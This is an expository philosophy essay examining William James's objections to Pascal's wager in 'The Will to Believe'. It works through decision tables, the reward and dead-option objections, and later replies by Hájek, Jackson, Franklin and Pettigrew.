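# William James's objection to Pascal's wager in "The Will to Believe"

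## Pascal's wager and what James said about it

Pascal's wager is an argument that a person should seek belief in God because any positive chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite stake. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal, a founder of probability theory, wrote it in the mid-seventeenth century. Philosophers call it a pragmatic argument because it appeals to the benefits of holding a belief and offers no evidence that the belief is true. In 1896 the American philosopher and psychologist William James made two objections to it in one paragraph of *The Will to Believe*, a lecture to university philosophy clubs. He argued that a faith reached by such a calculation would lack the inner life of real faith, and that a deity might gladly deny the believer the reward. He also argued that the wager cannot persuade a person for whom the religion on offer is not a real possibility. James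 nonetheless used the rest of the lecture to defend a right to believe without sufficient evidence.

### Pascal's argument

Pascal set out the wager in a fragment headed "Infinite—nothing" in his unfinished book *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, describes the fragment as two pieces of paper with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts. Readers therefore disagree about how many arguments it contains, but the main argument is clear enough.

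Pascal begins by arguing that God, if he exists, is infinitely beyond human understanding, so reason "can decide nothing" about whether he exists. Pascal compares the question to a coin that will land heads or tails at the far end of an infinite distance. An imagined objector replies that the right course is then not to bet at all. Pascal answers that nobody has this choice: "you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." Someone who declines the religious life while waiting for more information lives, in practice, like someone who bet against God.

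Since reason cannot settle whether God exists, Pascal turns to happiness. If you bet that God exists, you win everything if you are right and lose nothing if you are wrong. To the objection that this may be staking too much, Pascal replies by comparing the stake with the prize. If you stake one life at even odds to win two, the bet is fair and you might take it. If the prize is three lives, you would be foolish to refuse, because half of three is more than the one you staked. But the actual prize is an eternity of happy life, so the odds need not be even. Pascal concludes that "there is no time to hesitate, you must give all" as long as there is one chance of winning against a finite number of chances of losing.

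Modern writers restate this with expected utility: take the value of each possible outcome of an act, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard table:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The symbol ∞ stands for the value of salvation. The three values marked f can be any numbers at all, provided that they are finite: f₁ is the value of a religious life in a world without God, f₃ the value of an irreligious life in that world, and f₂ the unbeliever's lot if God exists. (Some readers think Pascal meant f₂ to be infinitely bad, which would only help him.) Write p for the probability that a person gives to God's existence, so that 1 − p is the probability that God does not exist. The expected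 utility of wagering for God is then

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and no finite loss can reduce it. The expected utility of wagering against God is p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. The bet on God wins.

The argument is so strong, or so suspicious, because the size of p doesn't affect its conclusion as long as p is above zero. With a prize of three lives for a stake of one, a sensible gambler refuses if the chance of winning is below one in three. An infinite prize has no such threshold, so a chance of one in a billion justifies the bet as well as one in two. The argument fails only for a person who sets p at exactly zero, since the comparison is then just between f₁ and f₃.

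The objector then accepts the argument but says he is "so made" that he "cannot believe". Pascal tells him that his passions are the obstacle and, instead of offering more proofs, advises him to copy people who once had the same trouble and got over it. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. This, Pascal says, "will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". (The French for "deaden your acuteness", *vous abêtira*, literally means "will make you a beast".) The objector says this is just what he fears. Pascal asks what he has to lose, and promises that he will become honest, humble and grateful, and so gain in this life too.

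For Pascal, wagering for God means taking up a way of life that he expects to lead to belief. He therefore does not ask anyone to believe by an act of will alone.

### James's lecture and its terms

James describes "The Will to Believe" as an address to the philosophical clubs of Yale and Brown in the 1897 book that reprinted it, *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*. He also gave the lecture to Harvard's graduate club. The Harvard Crimson's *Professor James Lectures Before the Graduate Philosophical Club* summarises that evening and announces the Yale lecture for the coming Friday. In the book's preface, James says he would not preach the freedom to believe to the Salvation Army or to a popular crowd, since most people need more caution in their beliefs. He thought academic listeners, "fed already on science", had the opposite weakness and had grown too timid to believe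 anything.

He blamed this timidity on a principle he took from the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for every one" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's reason was that although one unsupported belief may do little damage, a society that gets used to believing things without testing them will "sink back into savagery". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* points out that this is itself a pragmatic argument, because it judges believing by its consequences.

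To find the exceptions to Clifford's rule, James defines a hypothesis as anything that someone might propose for belief, and calls it live if it strikes a given person as a real possibility. His example of a dead hypothesis is belief in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. His New England listeners would find the idea not at all credible, while an Arab would find it at least possible, even without being a follower. Whether a hypothesis is live therefore depends on the person considering it, and James measures liveness by that person's willingness to act.

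James calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, which is live when both hypotheses are. It is forced when not choosing has the same effect as choosing one of the two. "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, but "Choose between going out with your umbrella or without it" is not, because you can stay at home. An option is momentous when it is unique, has high stakes or cannot be undone. James imagines the Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen inviting you to join his North Pole expedition. The offer will probably never come again, and if you refuse it, you lose the prize as surely as if you tried and failed. A chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that leads nowhere has lost only time, so that option is trivial. James calls an option genuine when it is live, forced and momentous, and he claims a right to let feeling decide genuine options that evidence cannot settle.

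Pascal's wager easily passes two of these three tests. It is forced, since Pascal himself insisted that nobody can avoid betting, and it is momentous, since eternal happiness is at stake. The remaining test is whether the option is live.

### The passage on Pascal

James first retells the wager in a free but mostly fair translation. He keeps the coin, the infinite prize, the holy water and even the awkward French verb *abêtira*. He also repeats Pascal's boldest line, that you should bet on God even if there were infinitely many chances and only one of them were God's. Pascal himself falls back on a finite number of chances of loss. His formula requires this, since one chance in an infinity is not an ordinary positive probability.

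James tells his listeners that they "probably feel" religious faith is down to "its last trumps" when it is expressed in the language of the gaming-table. This is a complaint about the wager's tone and doesn't address its arithmetic. Voltaire had already made the same complaint when he called the wager "a bit indecent and childish" for so grave a subject.

In the next sentence James says that Pascal's own belief in masses and holy water surely "had far other springs", and that the famous page is only an argument for others, "a last desperate snatch at a weapon" against the unbelieving heart. Grammatically, the "desperate snatch" can only be Pascal's page. Readers often take it to be the faith of the person who accepts the wager, as if James were sneering at converts. The end of Pascal's fragment supports James's claim that Pascal's faith had other sources, because Pascal presents himself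 there as a man who has knelt in prayer "both before and after it".

James turns to the convert only after this. He writes that "we feel" such a convert's faith, which began in a "mechanical calculation", would not have "the inner soul of faith's reality". He adds that, in the deity's place, we would "probably take particular pleasure" in denying these believers their infinite reward. In this last remark, the reward objection, James says what he and his listeners would do in God's position, hedges it with "probably", and gives enjoyment as the motive. He does not argue that justice requires God to turn these people away, or even say that God would do it.

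James's objection is thin as theology, but it points to a weakness in Pascal's decision table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists James among the critics who think the table needs more rows, because there may be several ways to wager for God, and God may not reward them all equally. Some believers would then receive the infinite reward, while those who wagered only to gain it might receive a finite one. Defenders of the wager reply, among other things, that an honest effort to believe already shows the pure heart that a god would reward.

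James then moves, without saying so, to a different objection, the dead-option objection. He says that unless a person already has some tendency to believe in masses and holy water, Pascal's option "is not a living option". He adds that no Turk ever took to them because of the wager, and that even to "us Protestants" they seem such "foregone impossibilities" that Pascal's logic, "invoked for them specifically", has no effect.

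The word "specifically" matters because James had told the same listeners a few minutes earlier that Christianity and agnosticism were both live for them. Catholic practice was dead for them. So for them the objection counts against Pascal's remedy for unbelief but leaves the bet on God's existence largely unaffected.

James imagines a letter from the Mahdi to show a case in which the whole religion is dead. It begins, "I am the Expected One whom God has created in his effulgence". The Mahdi promises infinite happiness to those who confess him and says that those who do not will lose the light of the sun. He therefore tells the reader to weigh an infinite gain if he is genuine against a finite sacrifice if he is not. Pascal's table fits the letter exactly if the heading of the first column is changed to "The Mahdi is genuine", and the formula gives ∞ for any p above zero.

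James uses the Mahdi's letter to make a claim about what can move people. He finds no fault with the Mahdi's logic, which "would be that of Pascal", but says the Mahdi "would vainly use it on us" because the people he addresses have no tendency to act on the hypothesis. Readers sometimes mistake this for the many-gods objection, which holds that the wager's reasoning must be faulty because it supports rival religions equally well. The French philosopher Denis Diderot had made that objection in 1746, when he remarked that an imam could reason just as well as Pascal did. A defender of the wager could accept James's claim and reply that people ought to be moved anyway.

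The two objections concern different people. The reward objection applies only to someone for whom the wager has worked, who has done the calculation, gone to mass, come to believe, and now faces a deity who dislikes how that belief began. The dead-option objection concerns someone whom the calculation never moves to act. Answering one objection therefore doesn't answer the other.

### "A regular clincher"

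James discusses Pascal's wager while building up the case that he means to answer, which affects how much weight the passage can bear. He opens section II of the lecture by saying that some facts make our convictions look like the work of will and feeling, while others make the will look powerless once the intellect has reached a conclusion. He starts with the second kind. Nobody can decide to believe that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, or that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. James then introduces Pascal as someone who seems to ask for this kind of belief at will. This is a little unfair, since Pascal recommends taking holy water as a way to come to believe. After discussing Pascal, James calls the talk of believing at will "simply silly" and then, from the point of view of science, "vile", and he ends the section by quoting Clifford's rule at length.

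James presents part of his objection as his audience's feelings. He introduces the complaint about the gaming-table with "You probably feel" and the complaint about calculated faith, including the remark about the deity's pleasure, with "We feel". This doesn't show that he disowned these feelings, since the "we" includes him. But he never argues for them, and he does not mention the deity's pleasure again in the lecture. By contrast, he states the point about living options flatly ("It is evident that"), in terms he has already defined and keeps using to the end.

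In Section III, James first compliments Clifford's side and then argues against it. He accepts that the will cannot revive a dead hypothesis, but says that it was mostly the will that killed it, in a broad sense that includes fear, hope, prejudice, imitation and the pressure of one's social set. He tells his listeners that they believe in molecules, democracy and Protestant Christianity "all for no reasons worthy of the name". Feelings that arise after a belief has settled come too late to change it, unless earlier feelings have already been pushing the same way. In that case, James says, "Pascal's argument, instead of being powerless, then seems a regular clincher", the last step needed to complete a faith in masses and holy water.

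James's two verdicts on the wager are more compatible than they first seem. In section II he wrote that the option is dead "unless there be some pre-existing tendency" to believe, and section III is about people who have that tendency. On this view, the wager can bring people to faith only if they are already inclined to believe.

Quoting only half of James's discussion makes him look like either a critic or an ally of the wager. Surveys of objections to the wager cite only his remark about the deity's pleasure. Jordan (2017), a philosopher who has defended the wager at book length, opens a review with the "regular clincher" sentence and presents it as James's own assertion about Pascal's argument. He omits the preceding sentence, which the word "then" refers to, and replaces the mention of masses and holy water with an ellipsis.

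James's full lecture owes Pascal a good deal. His forced option restates Pascal's "you must wager", and he later quotes Pascal's line about the heart's reasons with approval. O'Connell (2018), in *William James on the Courage to Believe*, interprets the whole argument in light of that debt. The restriction to people who already lean towards belief applies beyond Pascal's wager. Brown (1996), in *William James's Will to Believe Revisited*, argues that the entire lecture concerns only beliefs that people already hold or feel drawn to, and that commentators went wrong for decades by neglecting liveness. Jordan (2018), in *The Wager and William James*, uses the idea to support Pascal, so that a wagerer need consider only the religions that are live for them.

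If the wager works only on people who already lean towards belief, it matters whom Pascal was writing for. The objector in his dialogue may well be someone it could persuade, because James measures how live a hypothesis is by a person's willingness to act on it. The objector says that he cannot believe, which suggests a dead hypothesis, but he accepts the argument and asks what he should do. Pascal describes him as someone who would like to attain faith and does not know the way.

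## Would a god refuse to reward a calculated faith?

James's claim that a god would refuse to reward a calculated faith is only a guess. It may still weaken the wager, because anyone deciding whether to bet has to allow for the possibility that he was right.

### Putting the doubt into the table

With the extra rows that Alan Hájek, author of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the wager, draws from James's remark, the decision table becomes:

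| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God by calculation | ∞ with probability q, otherwise finite | f₁ |
| Come to faith in some other way | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Here q is the probability that God, if he exists, rewards a faith that began in calculation. (The second row assumes, for simplicity, that he always rewards other kinds of faith.) James's deity withholds the reward and does nothing worse, so the disappointed bettor's lot is finite. The expected utility of the first row is

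p × q × ∞ + finite terms = ∞

for any p and q above zero. If you think there is one chance in a thousand that God exists, and one in a thousand that he would overlook your calculation, you still have a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward. James said only that the deity would "probably" refuse. To defeat the wager in this form he needs the refusal to be certain.

Pascal thought the reward was uncertain. He was a Jansenist, a follower of a strict Catholic movement which taught that God saves the people he chooses, whatever their merits. Franklin (2018) points out in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that, under this theology, a person who wagers for God gives grace a chance to act but may still not be among the chosen.

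The objection is stronger against versions of the wager that promise a finite reward, which many defenders now prefer. Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, explains one reason for this preference: if several religions promise an infinite reward, they all have the same infinite expected utility, and using a very large finite reward instead breaks the tie. Franklin adds that a finite mind may be unable to value anything infinitely. He notes that clergy struggle to raise even finite sums of money from people to whom they promise an infinite return.

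You might give God's existence a probability p of 0.01, value the reward at 1,000,000, and expect to lose 100 by living religiously, whether or not God exists. If q is the probability that God, if he exists, would reward a calculated faith, the expected reward is 0.01 × q × 1,000,000, or 10,000 × q. The bet is excellent if q is 0.5, since the expected reward is 5,000, but not worth taking if q is 0.005, since the expected reward is then only 50. It breaks even at q = 0.01. In general, the break-even value of q is the loss divided by the product of p and the reward.

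So q now matters, but in this example the bet turns bad only if the deity is more than 99% likely to refuse. The objection weakens further as p rises. The philosopher Michael Rota, whose argument Jackson summarises, holds that committing to a Christian life is rational if Christianity is at least 50% likely to be true. With p at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the bet breaks even when q is one in 5,000.

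### A better route to the same reward

If the reward is infinite, doubts about q don't weaken the wager, but the same reasoning supports many other actions equally well. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that on Pascal's own premises, tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads is as good as wagering outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. Going out for a hamburger is just as good if there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway.

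The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed a rule that solves this problem for the wager. When the expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the option most likely to bring the reward. Jackson accepts a version of it, since anyone would prefer a 90% chance of an infinite good to a 10% chance of the same good. Franklin agrees, and thinks that if the arithmetic of infinity conflicts with this preference, that is a reason not to model Pascal's prize with it.

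The rule is sensible, but it makes James's objection relevant again. If one should choose the more probable route to an infinite reward, then q matters even when the reward is infinite. A defender of the wager can't appeal to probability to dismiss the coin toss and also ignore a low q because the reward is infinite.

The wager also depends on r, the chance that God, if he exists, rewards someone who never makes the bet. Under Schlesinger's rule, the wager fails whenever r is higher than q, even if q is high. In the finite example, betting is worthwhile only if q exceeds r by more than 0.01, so a q of 0.5 is not enough if r is 0.495. The wager can fail even if God does not dislike bettors. If a forgiving God saved everyone, q and r would be equal, and the reward would give no reason to bet.

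Pascal knew people who thought r was fairly high. Franklin notes that the Jesuits of his day, whom Pascal attacked in his *Provincial Letters*, held that good works done with a good intention might save a person. Pascal had to ridicule this view because, if it were true, both sides of his bet might carry the infinite reward.

Smilansky (2022), in *Reversing Pascal*, argues that the secular side may even be safer. Many people who profess belief in an all-knowing God who punishes sin still cheat their customers or their spouses, though hardly anyone speeds past a police car. Smilansky doubts that weak will or irrationality can explain so many cases, because the same people carefully hide their affairs from their spouses. He concludes that many of them don't really believe, or believe only weakly, and that a religious life adds risks of hypocrisy and self-deception. A God who cares about morals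 would arguably punish a religious wrongdoer more than a secular one. But Smilansky allows that his charge doesn't apply to most believers, so someone with good reason to expect to live honestly as a believer can discount much of the extra risk.

The rival route might also be religious. Franklin thinks a modern educated person should respond to the wager by seriously investigating religion, through reading, talking to believers and perhaps prayer. Suppose such an investigation has a 60% chance of ending in belief, and there is a 90% chance that God rewards that belief. The overall chance of reward is then 54%. Suppose Pascal's regime of masses has a 90% chance of producing belief, but only a 50% chance that God rewards it, which makes 45% overall. Schlesinger's rule then favours the investigation, and James's objection becomes advice on how to look for God. But someone who chooses the investigation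 for its better odds of reward is still calculating, and a deity who dislikes calculation might dislike this too, so the advice works only if the investigator's motive changes along the way.

### Gods who prefer doubters

The objection is more threatening to the wager if God might reward people for refusing to bet, or punish those who do bet. J. L. Mackie, an atheist philosopher, suggested in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that a god might look more kindly on honest doubters, and on atheists who followed the evidence, than on people who manipulated their own understanding for gain. A believer's blog post, *L 3.3* (2010), replies that God can tell genuine faith from the faith of "people seeking fire insurance" and will treat each accordingly. The post is meant to defend belief, but it concedes James's point about the bettor.

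Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, imagines a deity called the Perverse Master, who inflicts infinite torment on anyone who believes in any supernatural being, including himself, and gives infinite bliss to everyone else. This deity punishes believers regardless of how they came to believe, so Martin's argument is closer to the many-gods objection than to James's.

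Martin argues that the infinite gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the finite burdens of religion, so unbelief has the higher expected utility. But infinity minus infinity is undefined in the arithmetic that the wager uses, so the cancelling is not legitimate as it stands. With finite values, Martin gets his result only if the two deities are about equally probable. For example, if heaven is worth 1,000,000 and hell −1,000,000, the burden of religion is still 100, and God has a probability of 0.01 and the Perverse Master 0.001, then belief has an expected utility of 10,000 − 1,000 − 100 = 8,900, and unbelief has −10,000 + 1,000 = −9,000.

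Franklin would give the Perverse Master a probability of zero because nobody has offered any reason to believe in him. Similarly, the risk committee of a nuclear power plant doesn't spend money on every catastrophe a philosopher can imagine. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with Pascal's premise that reason can decide nothing about God, because a defender who says that some gods are much less likely than others has used reason to decide a good deal about God.

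Franklin also considers a God who is especially severe with people who adopt religion as a cover for greed to be an invention of philosophers, but that God is much harder to dismiss. Smilansky quotes Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, which lists the greedy among those who will not inherit the kingdom of God. He also quotes the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who ruled that God will not let a man repent if he says to himself, "I will sin and then, repent". Maimonides thus thought that calculation could spoil a religious act. But his sinner calculates in order to go on sinning, while Pascal's convert starts to change his life at once. The ruling therefore makes James's deity more credible, but it doesn't settle whether the convert would share the sinner's fate.

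### Can a bet turn into faith?

Franklin argues that attacking the wagerer's motives is an *ad hominem* fallacy, because a person's motives for accepting a conclusion have no bearing on whether the argument for it is valid. This reply works against Voltaire, who only found the wager undignified, but not against James, because in his objection the motive affects the payoff. If God cares why people believe, the table of payoffs should take their reasons into account.

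Pascal himself answers that the calculation only starts a process in which religious practice weakens the passions. Franklin adds that Pascal, as a Jansenist, regarded faith as an undeserved gift from God, so a person can only clear away obstacles to it. Pascal attacked the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond for teaching that someone might be saved by acting as if he loved God, without inwardly loving him. Grumball (2013), in the doctoral thesis *Pascal's Wager*, similarly reads the holy water and the masses as an experiment to see whether faith arises, and rejects the common idea that Pascal wanted people to fake belief to convince God.

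On this reading, Pascal and James agree that a faith consisting only of calculation and ritual is worthless, but disagree about whether the convert has to stay at that stage. If God then gives the convert real faith, James's deity would be refusing to reward faith that it gave. This is a good reply for anyone who shares Pascal's theology, but a weaker one for someone who thinks that habit and the company of believers produced the faith.

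Feser (2025), in *Mackie on Pascal's Wager*, reports Mackie's charge that Pascal recommends self-deception, since working on your passions until you believe means suppressing your critical faculties. Jordan replies that self-deception is a serious problem when people instil a belief they take to be false, but hardly a problem when they think the evidence is evenly balanced. *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief* points out that you could not make yourself believe that a twenty-foot rhinoceros with pink polka dots is hiding in the college gymnasium. But reason can settle that question, and Pascal thought it could not settle whether God exists.

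Feser, a Catholic who has never liked the wager, offers a limited defence of it for someone who already finds Christianity very plausible. Such a person may suspect that his remaining doubts are a symptom of the damage original sin has done to his judgement. Feser compares him to the mathematician John Nash in the film *A Beautiful Mind*, who learns to ignore his delusions until they trouble him less. The wager then only completes a move towards belief that reason began, much as in James's "regular clincher" passage. Because this faith doesn't rest on calculation alone, the reward objection is weaker against it. But in making the comparison with Nash, Feser assumes that the doubts are the illness, and a doctrine that explains away doubts about itself deserves some suspicion.

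Hájek defends people who try to believe and fail by saying that their honest effort shows a pure heart. This doesn't fully answer James, who asked what the convert wants. Effort shows that he wants something badly, but not what he wants, since people also strive very hard for money.

Schlesinger's reply does address that question. According to Hájek's summary, he held that the pleasure of salvation is "of the most exalted kind", and that if seeking it is greed, it is a "noble greed". This is persuasive if the convert wants salvation for what religious people say it is, which is closeness to God. But the decision table represents salvation only as ∞, so the recommended choice is the same for someone who pictures heaven as an endless holiday as it is for a mystic.

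Rota argues that people can also wager for moral reasons, such as the good of their family and friends, or what God would want of them if he existed. This answers the charge that the wager is selfish, but not the charge that it is calculating, since a father can work out his children's expected utility as mechanically as his own. James seems to have disliked both the selfishness and the calculation, and he did not say which would offend God.

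### Jackson's faithful wagerer

*Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager* (Jackson, 2023) is the fullest reply to James. Jackson opens with James's remark about the deity and aims to show that a wagerer can have real faith. She lists Mackie's book and Joshua Golding's chapter "The Role of Pascal's Wager in Authentic Religious Commitment" (2018) among the works that raise the objection.

Jackson defines taking the wager as committing to God largely for reasons other than evidence, whether by believing or by living as if God exists. The wagerer she has in mind thinks that if God exists, knowing him would be so valuable that even the possibility is a strong reason to seek him.

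To say what faith is, she uses the example of having faith that a friend will win a basketball game. You want the friend to win, you think it likely enough, you don't give up as soon as a player gets hurt, and you are committed to the team. So a person has faith that God exists if she

- has a positive attitude towards his existence, such as wanting it to be true;
- has a positive view of its likelihood, such as believing it or thinking it probable;
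- holds on in the face of new evidence against it;
- has a commitment to God.

Jackson finds all four in her wagerer, who wants God to exist, gives his existence a probability above zero, and has made the commitment. The wagerer keeps that commitment when contrary evidence turns up, partly because her reasons for making it were not mainly about evidence.

The second condition is a problem because the wager requires only that God's existence have a probability above zero, and Jackson admits that someone who gives it a probability of 0.01 hardly seems to have faith. Her first answer is that faith may be compatible with low probabilities. A person might think one religion is unlikely but still more likely than any other they take seriously, and some philosophers hold that this can be enough even for rational belief.

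Jackson's other answer is that such a person can still hope. Hope requires only that you want something and don't rule it out. You can hope your picnic stays dry when there is a 95% chance of rain, and you can hope for a win without having faith in one when all five of the friend's starting players are injured. Jackson adds a commitment to God as a third condition, to distinguish a hope that someone builds a life on from a hope about the weather. She also borrows the case of two prisoners who both long for freedom and know it is possible, though one hopes and the other despairs. On the account she cites, the hopeful prisoner focuses on how good freedom would be, and the despairing one on how unlikely it is. She thinks the wagerer resembles the hopeful prisoner.

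Jackson makes only three claims about whether God would reward hope: a hopeful commitment raises the chance of salvation compared with no commitment, theologians disagree about what salvation requires, and hope may grow into faith. Hope probably has a lower q than faith. That matters in the finite example, where p was 0.01, the same figure at which Jackson falls back on hope. The bet is still worth taking there if the chance that God rewards a hopeful commitment is more than 1% and unbelievers have no chance of reward.

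Jackson's four conditions are less useful against James than they appear. A man who wants God to exist only because he wants the prize still has a positive attitude towards God's existence, so he meets one condition. If he also thinks God's existence is likely, sticks to his bet and goes to mass every week, he meets the other three. Yet he is the kind of person James was complaining about. Jackson excludes him by describing the wagerer as someone who wants to know God, and her reply depends mostly on that description.

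James would probably have wanted something more inward as well. Jackson argues that faith does not require warm feelings, because a Christian who "isn't feeling it" but goes to church anyway seems to show faith. James thought that a calculated faith lacked the "inner soul" of faith, and someone who sides with him may think that Jackson's definition leaves this out. Still, plenty of religious people go through long periods without warm feelings, and it would be harsh to say that they lose their faith each time.

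Jackson grants that people can take the wager from bad motives and says she only wants to show a way of taking it from good ones. She succeeds. She also concludes, more broadly, that anyone who takes the wager has either faith or hope, but even if that is true, it does not make every wagerer's motives good. James spoke of "believers of this pattern", and Jackson's wagerer may not fit the pattern. If so, no single value of q applies to everyone who does Pascal's calculation, because a mercenary and a person who longs to know God can start from the same decision table and have very different chances of the reward.

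### Where a belief comes from

A passage in section VI of James's lecture fits poorly with his objection, although he does not connect the two. He says there that an empiricist judges a hypothesis by what it leads to, not where it comes from. A man may have acquired it "by fair means or by foul", and passion or accident may have suggested it, but what counts is whether later thinking and experience continue to confirm it. A wagerer could fairly ask why calculation should be the one origin that ruins a belief.

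This helps the wager's defender only in part, because James is talking there about what makes a hypothesis true, and the reward objection is about what a person's faith is worth. A nephew who visits his rich aunt to get into her will may be right that she is kind, and she may still leave the money to someone else. But if a bad start doesn't count against the belief itself, James needs a separate reason, which he doesn't give in the lecture, why it should count forever against the believer, even when the nephew has come to love his aunt after twenty years of visits.

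## Live options and James's own case for faith

James's own defence of faith explains why he thinks live hypotheses matter, which is what the dead-option objection rests on.

### The argument in steps

James states his thesis in section IV of the lecture. When evidence cannot settle a genuine option, he says, our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and wishes) "not only lawfully may, but must" settle it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

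1. Evidence cannot settle some genuine options.
2. Someone who suspends belief in such a case avoids error, but risks missing a truth and any good that comes only to those who believe it.
3. No rule of reason makes the fear of error outrank the hope of truth. A person who puts safety first is following a feeling too.
4. So a person may believe the hypothesis.

By "must", James means that feeling decides the matter whatever we do, because leaving the question open is also a choice. He doesn't mean that everyone has to believe, and near the end he tells his listeners that "we may wait if we will".

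The first step rules out most questions. James thinks scientific questions hardly ever force a choice on anyone, so a person with no theory of X-rays can calmly go on weighing the evidence. His argument is mainly about morals, personal relations and religion.

Clifford would object to the third step. James attributes Clifford's caution to a "private horror of becoming a dupe" and compares him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets hurt. But Clifford was worried about other people. James quotes Clifford's comparison of an unsupported belief to a pestilence that may spread to the rest of the town, and he never answers it. He claims a right to believe "at our own risk", which doesn't obviously cover errors that harm other people.

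### Faith that helps to make itself true

In James's best-known examples, believing something helps bring it about. Whether you like me often depends on whether I assume you do and show you some trust. If I stand aloof until I have proof, James says, "ten to one your liking never comes". In his other example, a few robbers can loot a train full of individually brave passengers because only the robbers count on one another. If every passenger believed the whole carriage would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

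These cases are a problem for Clifford's rule as he worded it, though perhaps a smaller one than James thought. If I know that trust usually wins people over, I already have some evidence that you will like me once I trust you. The train case is harder, because one passenger's faith is not enough. If he believes that the others will rise and they stay in their seats, he gets shot.

Nobody's faith can bring God into existence, so for religion James needs a different kind of case, in which belief opens the way to evidence. He imagines a man in a company of gentlemen who "asked a warrant for every concession" and believed no one's word without proof. The man would cut himself off from friendships that a more trusting person would make. Similarly, someone who demands proof from the gods before making any advance might never make their acquaintance. Jordan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's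 entry on pragmatic arguments, uses "dependent" for truths that belief helps to create and "restricted" for claims whose evidence only believers can get.

Claims that proof comes only to believers are much easier to abuse than claims anyone can check. A fortune-teller can say that her proof comes only to people who trust her, and someone who already believes is not the best judge of whether proof has arrived. James's comparison to a man among gentlemen also assumes that there is someone to meet, since that man can at least see the gentlemen.

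A blog post, *the two wills to believe* (2018), distinguishes two arguments in James's lecture. The first is about self-fulfilling belief, which the post illustrates with James's mountain climber, who is more likely to leap a chasm if he thinks he can. The second is about risk. Everyone has to balance the duty to believe truths against the duty to avoid errors, and there is no uniquely rational way to do it, so deciding that the evidence is good enough always involves a value judgement. The post notes that some scholars find only the first argument in James. If they were right, the lecture would do little to support belief in God, so its case for faith has to rest mainly on the argument about risk.

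### Weighing truth against error

Suppose that a true belief is worth R, a false one costs W, and suspending judgement is worth 0. If p is the probability that a hypothesis is true, the expected value of believing it is

p × R − (1 − p) × W

This is at least 0 when p is at least W/(R + W). Someone who cares equally about gaining truth and avoiding error (W = R) can believe a claim when its probability is at least 0.5. Someone for whom an error is nine times as bad as a truth is good (W = 9R) needs a probability of at least 0.9. Clifford and James can agree about the evidence but disagree about whether to believe, because they put different values on W.

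The threshold for belief never falls below 0.5, however much a person loves truth and however little they mind being wrong. With R = 9W, the formula gives a threshold of only 0.1, but disbelief is also a way of being right. It gains R if the hypothesis is false and loses W if it is true, so it does better than belief whenever p is below 0.5. A lover of truth who thinks there is one chance in ten that God exists should therefore be an atheist.

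Richard Pettigrew worked this out in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2016). In an example from his 2015 draft, someone for whom the badness of being wrong (W) is twice the value of being right (R) needs a probability of two-thirds to believe that God exists. He also finds an odd consequence of making R greater than W. A person who believes both that God exists and that God does not exist is sure to be right once and wrong once, which is then a better result than suspending judgement on both.

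Pettigrew then tries a decision rule that uses no probabilities. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst possible outcomes. In his example someone has picked a number from 1 to 9, and W is three times R. If you give the best outcome a weight above three-quarters, the rule requires you to choose one number and believe that it was picked and the other eight were not. Pettigrew remarks that the nine could equally be eight religious hypotheses and atheism. He concludes that James was right, since a person who is willing to take risks can rationally choose one hypothesis when the evidence favours none.

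This vindicates James, but with a serious drawback. The rule has the same result if the number lies between 1 and 900, and someone who sincerely believes that you picked 412 has made a mistake. James would not defend such a person, because a guess about a number is neither momentous nor forced. The argument needs his restrictions to rule out such beliefs, and Pettigrew's model mostly omits them.

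Philosophers still disagree about the third step. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, asks whether there is more than one rational way to weigh truth against error. If so, that seems to support permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational attitude. Pettigrew defends a broad version of permissivism in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), and Jackson applies permissivism to God's existence. A juror with inconclusive evidence might rationally believe either that Smith is guilty or that he isn't, and Jackson thinks many people are in a similar position about God. If she is right, a person who chooses between belief and agnosticism for a practical reason need not be irrational, because the evidence already allowed both. This is probably the most defensible modern version of James's claim, but it doesn't help someone whose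 evidence is clearly against God's existence.

### Is it a wager after all?

To apply his argument to religion, James reduces religion to two affirmations. The first is that the best things are "the more eternal things", which he also puts as "Perfection is eternal". The second is that believing the first already makes our lives better, or leaves us "better off even now". James adds that most of his listeners think of the eternal as a person, so it makes sense to talk of meeting it half-way. If religion is true, believers gain a "vital good", so the option is momentous. It is also forced, because a person who waits for more evidence loses that good as surely as one who disbelieves. James compares the person who waits to a man who never proposes to a woman because he isn't perfectly sure she will prove an angel.

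The argument differs from Pascal's in several ways, some of which Jackson lists:

| | Pascal's wager | James's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | You should seek belief | You may believe |
| Benefit | Infinite | Finite |
| When it comes | Mainly after death | In this life |
| Where it applies | Wherever God's existence has a positive probability | Only to genuine options that evidence leaves open |

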